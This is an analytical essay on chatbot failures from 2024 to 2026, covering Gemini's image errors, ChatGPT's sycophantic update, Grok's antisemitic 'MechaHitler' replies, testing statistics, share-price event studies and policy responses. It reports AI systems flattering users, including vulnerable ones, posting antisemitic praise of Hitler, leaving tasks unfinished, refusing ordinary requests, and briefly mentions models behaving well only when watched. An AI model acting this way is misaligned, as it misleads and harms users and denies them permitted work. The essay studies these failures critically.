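If a fault affects a fraction p of answers, the chance that one answer is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that all n answers are fine is (1 − p)^n. A fault that affects half of all answers will appear within five tests 97% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a developer needs 3/p tests for a 95% chance of catching a rarer fault. That is about 300 tests for a fault that affects one answer in 100, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000.

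By the same rule, a chatbot that completes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%.

Rare faults matter because so many people use these products. By May 2026, 900 million people were regularly using Gemini, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). If each of them asked one question a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would produce 90,000 bad answers daily.

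The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that cause trouble. Suppose half of all requests for historical people go wrong, but only one test prompt in 1,000 is such a request. The fault then appears in one test in 2,000, and the developer needs about 6,000 tests to be fairly sure of seeing it. A tester who types only historical requests needs five. No number of tests will find the fault if the set contains no historical requests, or if the scoring rewards the fault, as thumbs-up ratings rewarded ChatGPT's flattery.

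More testing would very probably have caught the problems with Gemini's pictures if some of it had involved historical figures. It would probably have caught the worst text answers too. Few people ask a chatbot to compare anyone with Hitler, but a tester looking for failures would soon try it.

Catching the other faults of 2024 would have required a different kind of test. Thousands of extra prompts would not have exposed ChatGPT's faulty kernels if OpenAI had run them only on unaffected chips. A bigger sample of typical searches would have done little to help Google catch its faulty answer about eating rocks, because almost nobody had asked that question before.

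Laziness is even harder to catch in testing because it is a matter of degree. Any version of ChatGPT leaves some programming tasks unfinished, so the developer has to compare how often each version does so. If an update raises the share of unfinished tasks from 10% to 15%, the developer needs nearly 700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

### Whether Google tested too little

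Sergey Brin said in March 2024 that the trouble with Gemini's pictures was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as quoted in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He also said that anyone who red-teams an AI model will find "weird corner cases". The summary in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI* applies this second remark to the pictures, but the transcript shows that Brin was talking about a newer text model.

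On 23 February, in a post that Stratechery reproduced, Nate Silver wrote that asking for a picture of a group of people, such as Vikings or ice-hockey players, was "the base case, not an edge case". He thought that Gemini was doing exactly what Google had instructed, and that the puzzle was how such a valuable company had approved it.

A fault this common would turn up in ten minutes of casual use, which supports Silver's view. "Not thorough" suggests a smaller problem, a gap in a large programme of tests. Either nobody at Google asked for images of people from history, or somebody did and Google launched anyway.

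The warning about "overdiversification" that Mike Solana reported points to the second possibility. According to Android Authority's summary of Wired's investigation, employees who tried an unfiltered version of the image generator found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged the product team to block all pictures of people. A block would have prevented the failure in February, even though these testers were worried about the opposite bias. Android Authority thinks Google then overcorrected for the bias they had found. That is plausible, but both warnings come from unnamed employees, and neither account includes what the people who approved the launch had seen.

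Wired also reported that Google overruled requests to delay its earlier chatbot, Bard, after pressing its reviewers to shorten checks that normally took months. Google replied that no team with a role in "green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching Bard. This reply does not rule out objections from testers who had no such role.

About 80,000 people had helped Google test Bard. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, told LAist that the company tests its products extensively internally, but that its staff are "in the same bubble". Such staff would still notice a female pope, but they might not think the picture was worth reporting, or feel comfortable reporting it. In a press report filed in the AI Incident Database, the computer scientist Wendy Hall blamed competition with OpenAI and thought Google had skipped the more basic check of whether the results made any sense.

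Different testing failures call for different remedies. If OpenAI never tried its new kernels on some of its chips, it needed to run more tests. Google tested AI Overviews at length on typical searches, but it needed to try stranger questions. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled expert testers who had doubts. It needed both a sycophancy test and a rule for when such doubts should stop a release.

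Willison considered that last decision "the biggest miss". Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies train AI models, is more sympathetic. It estimates that OpenAI was weighing hundreds of signals, and points out that models often feel odd during development for reasons nobody can explain. How much weight the testers' doubts deserved depends on how often such doubts turn out to be right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it hasn't said how many of the others its testers disliked. If they disliked all of them, their doubts in April were weak evidence. Even so, OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and written test prompts to check those doubts.

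Google has relied on approval ratings too. When an engineer asked whether people needed AI-written forecasts in the weather app on Google's phones, a senior director ordered a trial, and 90% of respondents gave the forecasts a thumbs-up. The trial showed that people liked the forecasts, but not whether they needed them.

### What viral failures leave out

Most of what outsiders know about these faults comes from examples that people chose to post. Users share an answer because it is funny or proves a political point, and hardly anyone shares an ordinary, correct one. When a prompt produces something outrageous, thousands of people copy the prompt, so one weakness can look like dozens.

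Fifty viral screenshots could come from an image generator that fails often or from one that fails rarely. If a generator makes 10 million pictures a day, a fault in one picture in 10,000 gives users 1,000 bad pictures to post each day, and a fault in one in ten gives them a million.

Such examples don't show how often Gemini failed. The Australian Academy of the Humanities wrote that requests for popes, Vikings, Founding Fathers and German soldiers returned "almost exclusively" people of colour. That fairly describes the posts, but Adi Robertson and other reporters got mixed results when they tried Gemini themselves.

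How hard people look for faults also varies. Brin said the pictures had prompted many people to test Gemini's text "deeply", so the flood of bad text answers in the last week of February was partly a result of more people looking for them. Users of a rival chatbot were not looking nearly as hard. People also have little to post when a fault makes answers only slightly worse, as the faults in Claude did in August 2025.

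A genuine screenshot proves that a fault exists. A fault that the public finds quickly may still be rare, because among millions of users even a one-in-a-million failure can appear on the first day. Reproduction by a few people is much better evidence of how common a fault is. If a fault affected only one answer in 1,000, a reporter who tried five times would have a 0.5% chance of seeing it. Several reporters saw Gemini's fault within a handful of requests, so its rate on those requests must have been far higher. This reasoning works best with someone like Robertson, who published the ordinary results along with the strange ones. If a thousand people try a prompt and only those who see the fault post their results, the posts show very little about its rate.

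Incident databases preserve these reports after the posts have disappeared and the company has fixed the answers, and they let developers look up what has gone wrong elsewhere. In May 2023, an Adobe customer complained about much the same fault that embarrassed Google nine months later. A Google tester who had read a record of that complaint would have had a prompt to try. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, though, so it tends to contain what journalists found interesting. It also doesn't record how many answers were fine, so counting its entries can't show which chatbot fails most often or whether chatbots are improving.

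### Using the public as testers

Some developers argue that laboratory testing cannot replace real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contends that "we must test systems in the real world" and proposes to do so in small steps, with measurements before and after each release. After the flattering update, the company repeated that its evaluations would not catch everything. It had also learned that many users now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

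Users type things that no tester would think of, and they do it on an enormous scale. At 100 million answers a day, a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would occur about every nine seconds, while a test team would need to run 30,000 prompts to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once.

But a failure helps a developer only if somebody recognises and reports it, and the people ChatGPT flattered were often pleased. Failures also harm users before the developer fixes them. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and some of them were asking about medication or eating disorders. The argument doesn't excuse Gemini's pictures either, because five requests would have revealed that fault without involving the public.

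A staged rollout keeps most of the benefit. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and 1% of its users get a new version, that version still gives about a million answers a day, including about 100 examples of a one-in-10,000 fault. OpenAI tested the flattering update this way, but the trial failed because the company measured the wrong thing.

A company can also decline to release a model. In 2022 Google's researchers chose not to offer a public demonstration of Imagen, the predecessor of the model behind Gemini's pictures, partly because of concerns about bias. AP recalled this decision in its report on Gemini and noted that competition had since increased the pressure to release such tools. By withholding Imagen, Google avoided embarrassment in 2022 but learned little about what the public would ask for.

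The journalist John Herrman doubts that any amount of testing can settle whether a general chatbot works. His Intelligencer article *ChatGPT and Google Gemini Are Both Doomed*, written a week after the pictures spread, uses the critic Emily Bender's word "unscoped" for products with no agreed purpose. A customer-service chatbot has a clear purpose, so everyone can tell when it works badly. Gemini might be a search engine, a writing assistant, a moral authority or a spokesman for Google, and users who assume different purposes will disagree about what counts as a failure. Herrman asks, for example, whether its image generator was making art or documenting reality.

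The argument is strongest where people disagree about the right answer. A tester can't mark a picture of an imaginary chief executive right or wrong until Google decides whether the default should reflect today's boardrooms. The argument is much weaker for most of the faults in the table. Whatever people think a chatbot is for, nobody wants it to answer an ordinary question with "grape-turn-tooth" or recommend putting glue on a pizza. Even the correct picture of a German soldier is fairly clear once the user has specified the year. A chatbot's maker can't test every possible use, but it can test the common ones and those most likely to do harm.

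A developer can also write part of the missing definition. OpenAI had done this for sycophancy in its Model Spec but had not built a sycophancy test to go with it.

Herrman expected general chatbots to become more evasive until they were useless. Gemini's growth since then suggests that he was wrong. Sippey (2024), in *gemini's voice*, also thought Herrman's headline overblown but agreed that giving the software a human-like character had caused much of the trouble. People hold a character responsible for its opinions in a way they don't with a list of search results.

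### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the software that prepares Grok's instructions and accidentally restored a set of old ones. The next day, the old instructions made Grok praise Hitler, post antisemitic replies and call itself "MechaHitler". The faulty version was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

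xAI found the cause through ablation, which means removing parts of a system and seeing whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Under a post about gardening, these would be harmless. Under a post by a neo-Nazi, they told Grok to match the neo-Nazi's tone and make the reply entertaining.

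xAI's explanation doesn't mention any test of the update before it went live. A suitable one would have been cheap. The company could have taken the full text that reached the model, added a few dozen hostile threads from X, and read the replies. The fault was certainly frequent enough to find this way. A letter to Musk that the Office of Senator Hickenlooper published, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), said that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Outsiders could count these replies because Grok posts in public. With ChatGPT or Gemini, only the company can do that.

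The old instructions may not fully explain the failure. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk first said that Grok had been too willing to comply with users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (Maginative, 2025). These accounts are compatible if the instructions brought out a tendency the model had already learned. If so, a safer prompt would hide the tendency without removing it.

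xAI promised to publish the corrected system prompt on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Publication lets outsiders spot a dubious instruction and argue about it. It would not necessarily have exposed this fault, because the old lines came from a change in the software. A published prompt shows what the company intends to send, and the model may receive something else.

### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

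OpenAI has revised its approval process for smaller changes as well as for new models. After a misconfigured experiment left many ChatGPT users with blank replies in February 2025, OpenAI said it would review risky experiments more closely instead of putting every experiment through the same process. It also planned automatic alerts to help engineers connect a rise in failures with a recent change. The alerts would shorten a fault like ChatGPT's nonsense replies in 2024, which a software change caused, but they wouldn't detect flattery, because a flattering reply is not a failed request.

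The most important change for faults of behaviour is OpenAI's May 2025 promise to let such faults block a release. Some evidence suggests that people inside the company can stop a launch. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, quotes the testimony. The quoted passage doesn't give the reasons for the delays, so we can't tell from it whether a chatbot's behaviour has ever been one of them.

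Monitoring now continues after release, at least for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models already released to the public. But it concerns catastrophic risks and the "systemic" risks defined in European law, so it would not cover a chatbot that drew Asian women in German uniforms.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a fuller account of the company's release process. The process has three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. While staff use the model, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. After public release,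 the safeguards address large-scale misuse and misalignment.

The middle stage is the most relevant to the faults of 2024 and 2025. Employees who used a new version of ChatGPT for their daily work would soon encounter gibberish or unfinished code. They would be less likely to notice flattery, and Sheth's objection about testers in a bubble also applies to OpenAI's staff. The 35-second limit is for research jobs, so it does not show how fast OpenAI could withdraw a bad version of ChatGPT. The withdrawal in April 2025 took about a day.

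OpenAI also wants written evidence of safety before it continues training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation, where a company has to set out a structured argument that its system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI models are hard to analyse so rigorously. A safety case could make it harder to overrule a tester quietly, because somebody would have to write down why the objection didn't matter.

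These procedures are mostly voluntary, and companies differ a good deal. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The index covers safety in general, including military uses of AI, so a poor grade doesn't mean a company's chatbot makes more mistakes.

Google has disclosed less than OpenAI about how it decides to release a model. In the spring of 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a public document that describes a model's capabilities, limitations and testing. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such disclosures at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including "assurance evaluations", but gave no results.

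Gemini 3 Pro did come with a model card later that year, as Willison noted. A card lets outsiders compare a model's scores with its predecessor's. It would have been of limited help in February 2024, because the pictures reportedly resulted from a separate rewriting step, which an accurate card for the image model could have omitted.

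## What the failures cost the companies

On Monday 26 February 2024, four days after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 4.4%. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* put the loss at more than $70 billion. No such figure exists for ChatGPT's failures because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time.

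### Alphabet's share price

The size of the loss depends on which days one counts. Solana wrote that "terrified investors fled" and put the loss at over $70 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a loss of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, from the Thursday of the pause into the following week. Mowshowitz found a fall of only 1.5% over a five-day window, which he took as a sign that investors did not think the incident was "that big a deal".

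These figures are compatible. If the shares fell 4.4% on Monday but only 1.5% over five days, they must have risen roughly 3% in the days before, when the pictures spread and Google withdrew the feature.

Economists try to separate the effect of an event from the general movement of the market with an event study. The basic formula is

abnormal return = actual return − return the market predicts

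The simplest prediction is that a share will do as well as the market. More careful studies estimate from past prices how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024) gives a fall of 0.4% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so the simple version for that Monday is

−4.4% − (−0.4%) = −4.0%

For a company worth about $1.8 trillion, a 4% loss is $72 billion. This is probably a slight overestimate, because 4.4% was the stock's largest fall during the day, while the index figure is for the close.

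The same calculation works for the longer period that Fox Business used and for an earlier incident. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, as Gemini was then called, showed the chatbot making a factual error about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, according to Valetkevitch (2023).

| Event | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return | Abnormal return, using the Nasdaq index |
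|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's error, 8 February 2023 | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6% | −6.0% |
| Gemini, 26 February 2024 | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0% | −4.3% |
| Gemini, from 22 February 2024 into the next week | −5.4% | −0.3% | −5.1% | −4.8% |

Share prices also move for no obvious reason, so an abnormal return means little until compared with its usual variation. If Alphabet's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from day to day, a four-point fall in one day is 2.7 times the usual variation and hard to dismiss as chance. Over five days, the usual variation grows by a factor of the square root of five, to about 3.4 points, so a 1.5-point fall is unremarkable. A short window makes a real effect easier to see, but anyone who picks the worst day after the fact will find a large fall in almost any month.

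The S&P 500 is an imperfect benchmark because it includes Alphabet. If Alphabet makes up 4% of the index, its own fall accounted for nearly half of the index's 0.4% decline. The index also includes rivals, whose shares can rise on a competitor's bad news. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel lifting the shares of its competitor AMD. If investors sold Alphabet to buy Microsoft, Microsoft's gain would lift the index and make Alphabet's loss look bigger than it was.

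None of this is large enough to account for the fall on 26 February, but the cause is much less clear. The pictures of German soldiers had been public for six days, and investors normally react to news within minutes or hours. By Monday they also had Gemini's text answers, including the comparison of Elon Musk with Hitler that Nate Silver had posted the day before, and a research note in which Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI". Reitzes had already argued that AI would change how people search, and he thought rivals would gain more if many users began to worry about Google's "hallucinations and bias".

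Solana put Google's annual profit at about $80 billion, so the fall in the company's market value equaled most of a year's earnings. A three-week-old feature cannot have been worth that much. The fall makes more sense if investors thought Google had become slightly more likely to lose its search business to a competitor.

The cost of the error in Bard's advertisement is also hard to isolate. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, blamed the $100 billion loss in market value on the wrong answer and on a Google event the same day that "failed to dazzle". Microsoft was then adding a chatbot to its own search engine, and both causes added to worries about Google's ability to compete. An event study can measure their combined effect but can't separate them.

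On 26 April 2024, two months after the Gemini row, Alphabet's shares rose 10% in a day after strong results. The Edge Malaysia reported that the rise added almost $200 billion to the company's value, nearly three times what it had lost on that Monday in February. This shows that one good quarter could reverse investors' fears about Google's place in AI. The incident may still have lowered Alphabet's value, since the shares might have risen further without it.

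The fear about search has not come true so far. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that revenue from search and related products had grown 17% in a year. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), this revenue grew 12% in the next quarter, and the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

### Studies of many incidents

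*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures lowered the companies' value, and the losses were larger at smaller companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

If that ranking is right, Bard's factual error should have cost Alphabet more than Gemini's pictures, and it did. But two events at one company are weak evidence, and Gemini's failure is hard to classify because it involved both inaccuracy, such as a picture of an Asian woman in a 1943 German uniform, and unfairness, such as a refusal to draw a white couple.

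*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a far larger average loss for banks, 21.04% after AI incidents, but its sample was only five companies. Four losses of 4% and one of 89% would give almost the same average, so it is weak evidence of what a typical bank would lose. Losses across the rest of the financial industry averaged only 0.13% over three days.

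Research on hacking, which goes back further, gives another reason for caution. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) measured how share prices responded to news of cyberattacks. The average effect passed a strict test of statistical significance with the usual method, but was no longer significant after a correction to the standard errors, which measure how uncertain an average is. Companies' share prices move together, so 100 incidents can provide much less information than 100 independent ones would. Anyone using the results for the 120 AI failures as a guide would want to know whether they hold after the same correction.

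Some companies' share prices may also have fallen in anticipation of AI failures. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, on the theory that the release made people think about what AI could do and how it could go wrong. They sorted companies by their earlier environmental, social and governance ratings. Over about two weeks, abnormal returns totaled −2.9% for the worst-rated fifth and 1.0% for the best-rated fifth. The effect was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

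The study excluded technology companies, so it doesn't measure Alphabet's risk, and it concerns a product launch rather than a failure. But its logic applies more widely. If investors see a 25% chance that a company will suffer a $40 billion AI scandal, its market value should already be about $10 billion lower. When the scandal comes, the value falls by only the remaining $30 billion, so an event study would understate the cost by a quarter.

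### Users

Both chatbots have far more users than they did in February 2024. Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI put the figure at 400 million in February 2025, a year after the nonsense answers. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) gives no figure for Gemini before October 2024, eight months after the pictures and a few weeks after Google began to restore them, so it can't show whether people left during the row.

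| | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| October 2024 | | 90 million |
| February–March 2025 | 400 million | 350 million |
| October 2025 | | More than 650 million |
| October–November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |

The last ChatGPT figure comes from Adam Fry, an OpenAI executive quoted in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Xinhua reports the last Gemini figure without saying whether it is monthly. The two columns are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly total but may not appear in a weekly one.

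More people are also paying for ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports over 100 million paying users in December 2026. OpenAI had reported just over 50 million individual subscribers in February.

Rapid growth can hide a considerable loss of users, so it does not show that the failures did no harm. ChatGPT grew from 100 million to 400 million users in 15 months, or nearly 10% a month. At that rate, if the nonsense answers had permanently driven away one user in twenty, new users would have replaced them in about 17 days. Gemini grew by about 31% a month between October 2024 and March 2025, fast enough to replace the same share in under a week.

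Growth also has causes unrelated to trust. Google can promote Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, and it has released much better models. In September 2025, Google credited its new image generator, Nano Banana, with bringing in 23 million new users, so image generation, which had embarrassed the company in 2024, became one of its main attractions.

An event study can at least compare Alphabet's share price with the rest of the stock market, but there is no similar comparison for the number of users Gemini lost. The ideal one would be a chatbot that launched in the same month, with the same advertising and the same access to Android phones, but without Gemini's image errors, such as the female pope. Rivals are a poor substitute because most had failures of their own, and because a user who leaves Gemini may well go to ChatGPT. Each such switch takes one user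 from Gemini and adds one to ChatGPT, so the gap between them would change by twice the loss.

Disappointing growth is just as hard to interpret. Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It was still just short of that in late July 2026, and AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the milestone on July 31. The delay followed the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, the protests over GPT-4o, and the rise of Gemini, and user totals alone can't separate their effects.

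Surveys come closer to measuring trust. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. The rise came after ChatGPT's release and before the failures of 2024. Those failures had no visible effect on the answers, although people could easily have lost confidence in Google without changing their answer to a question about AI in general.

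The clearest loss to Google's users was the ability to generate pictures of people. On the Monday of the share-price fall, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google hoped to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks". It took six months, and until then anyone who wanted such a picture had to use a competitor's product.

### The demands on Google

Politicians became involved almost at once. Brown (2024) reports in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Alphabet for all its documents and communications about Gemini's "inputs and content moderation". The request covered text and images, and included anything about promoting diversity, equity or inclusion. Austin Knudsen, Montana's attorney general, also asked for internal documents and accused Gemini of "deliberately" giving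 inaccurate information when it suited Google's politics.

Whether Google acted deliberately is disputed, and Jordan and Knudsen asked for roughly the internal records that could settle the question. Their requests cost Google money in legal expenses but did not themselves impose a penalty.

Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thought the government should stay out. She argued that many chatbots with different sensibilities serve people better, and quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared a diverse set of AI assistants to a free press. An advantage of this approach is that no official has to decide what neutral means. But Gemini's users could not see how the software had changed their requests, while newspaper readers can tell a conservative paper from a liberal one. The market has also produced less variety than Brown hoped. In the 2026 tests,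 even Grok and Gab's Arya gave more one-sided answers that leaned left than ones that leaned right.

### The order on "woke AI"

Politicians were still citing the pictures 17 months later. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in which he criticized a major AI model for changing the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name Google, but the examples are clearly Gemini's.

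The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

That exception is relevant to prompt rewriting. If Gemini rewrote prompts as reported, showing users the new wording would have made the judgment visible and might have satisfied the neutrality principle. The pictures of German soldiers would still have been historically inaccurate.

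Agencies' contracts must require the model to follow both principles. If a developer breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for the cost of removing the model. Developers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing, for example, system prompts and evaluations. The order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

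The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies have to obtain basic documents from the developer, including its acceptable use policy and a model card or something similar. They also need a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance sets no passing score for neutrality.

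A numerical standard would have been hard to choose because the developers' own bias tests give such different results. Without one, enforcement depends on what each agency considers partisan. An official who dislikes an answer about immigration could call it ideological, and the developer would have no agreed test to dispute the charge with. As with India's advisory to AI platforms, the safest response for the developer is to have the chatbot decline the question.

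The order covers only what the government buys, so a company could still sell the public an image generator with the same fault as Gemini's. But a developer with federal customers may prefer to train one model for everyone, in which case the government's definition of neutrality would also affect people who didn't choose it.

### Values and breakdowns

ChatGPT's nonsense drew no criticism comparable to the criticism of Gemini. It made the product useless for most of a day, but output such as "grape-turn-tooth" expressed no political opinion. OpenAI blamed a software bug the next evening, which left little to argue about.

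People read Gemini's pictures as a statement of what Google believed. Brown wrote that the controversy "wasn't really about AI at all, but the humans who create it". Americans were already arguing about diversity programmes, and a politician could use the pictures in that argument without explaining any technology. Fixing the pictures could not end the controversy, because it did not show whether Google had meant them.

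Other cases support this reading. In the same weeks, Microsoft's Copilot produced messages demanding that users worship it, but the incident was soon forgotten because hardly anyone thought the messages reflected what Microsoft wanted. Grok's output praising Hitler in July 2025 drew a letter from members of Congress, and Elon Musk's politics made it easy to treat the fault as a reflection of Grok's owner. Meta's and Adobe's image generators had faults similar to Gemini's, but they fit this reading less well, since the demands that Brown describes went to Alphabet. Google was a bigger target, and it had a reputation for liberal politics that Adobe lacked.

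The flattering update of April 2025 suggests that a chatbot failure can draw lasting attention without involving political values. Telling a user that a bad business plan is brilliant is neither left-wing nor right-wing, but sycophancy wasn't forgotten as quickly as the nonsense. It became part of lawsuits by Florida and eight other states, and of a subpoena on behalf of 42 states.

Part of the reason is that families could describe a particular person, in some cases a child, who had died or become ill. The states also accuse OpenAI of choosing to make ChatGPT this way, much as Knudsen accused Google of giving false information on purpose. The similarity between Gemini's pictures and ChatGPT's flattery is therefore broader than politics, because in both cases critics could plausibly say that the company had wanted something like this. A faulty inference kernel benefits nobody, so there is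 no company motive to investigate.

The order on "woke AI" puts federal contracts at risk, while the lawsuits could change the product for all users. On present evidence, flattery is more damaging to the companies, although it drew much less ridicule.

### The standing of AI safety

Mowshowitz worried that Gemini's failure would also hurt researchers outside Google who study whether advanced AI could escape human control. They often call their field AI safety, but companies also use "safety" for filters that refuse offensive requests and for efforts to reduce bias. Mowshowitz considered Gemini a failure of "AI ethics" and feared that the public would not distinguish this from AI safety. Someone who had watched a chatbot refuse to draw a white couple on safety grounds might assume that all safety work was like that.

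Brown's article shows how easily this happens. Gemini had declined to make an image of the Tiananmen Square massacre because pictures of real violence can be upsetting, and she called this a patronising kind of "safety", putting the word in quotation marks. She was right about the refusal, but it has nothing to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He recalled an image generator that had made George Washington black, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US government also removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

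Both governments wanted faster growth from AI, so Gemini alone does not explain these changes. Vance's main complaint was about regulation, particularly in Europe, and the pictures gave him a memorable example to support a position he would probably have taken anyway.

The British institute also kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The American government made a similar distinction in its *AI Action Plan*, published on the same day as the order on "woke AI". The plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to managing AI risks. It also recommended testing advanced models for threats to national security and doing more research into how models work and how to control them. This second group of recommendations suggests that Gemini's pictures did not discredit safety work as a whole. But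 the researchers working on bias, who had tried to stop image generators from drawing every doctor as a white man, lost official support.

Mowshowitz also saw a possible benefit in Google's failure. The company had lost money and reputation because it could not make a chatbot do what it intended, which gave every AI company a selfish reason to study how to control its models. OpenAI acted on that incentive when it decided to test for sycophancy after its own embarrassment. But the incentive is strongest for faults that users can see and share, such as Gemini's pictures of popes, so companies will test for those long before they check whether a model behaves well only when it is being watched.
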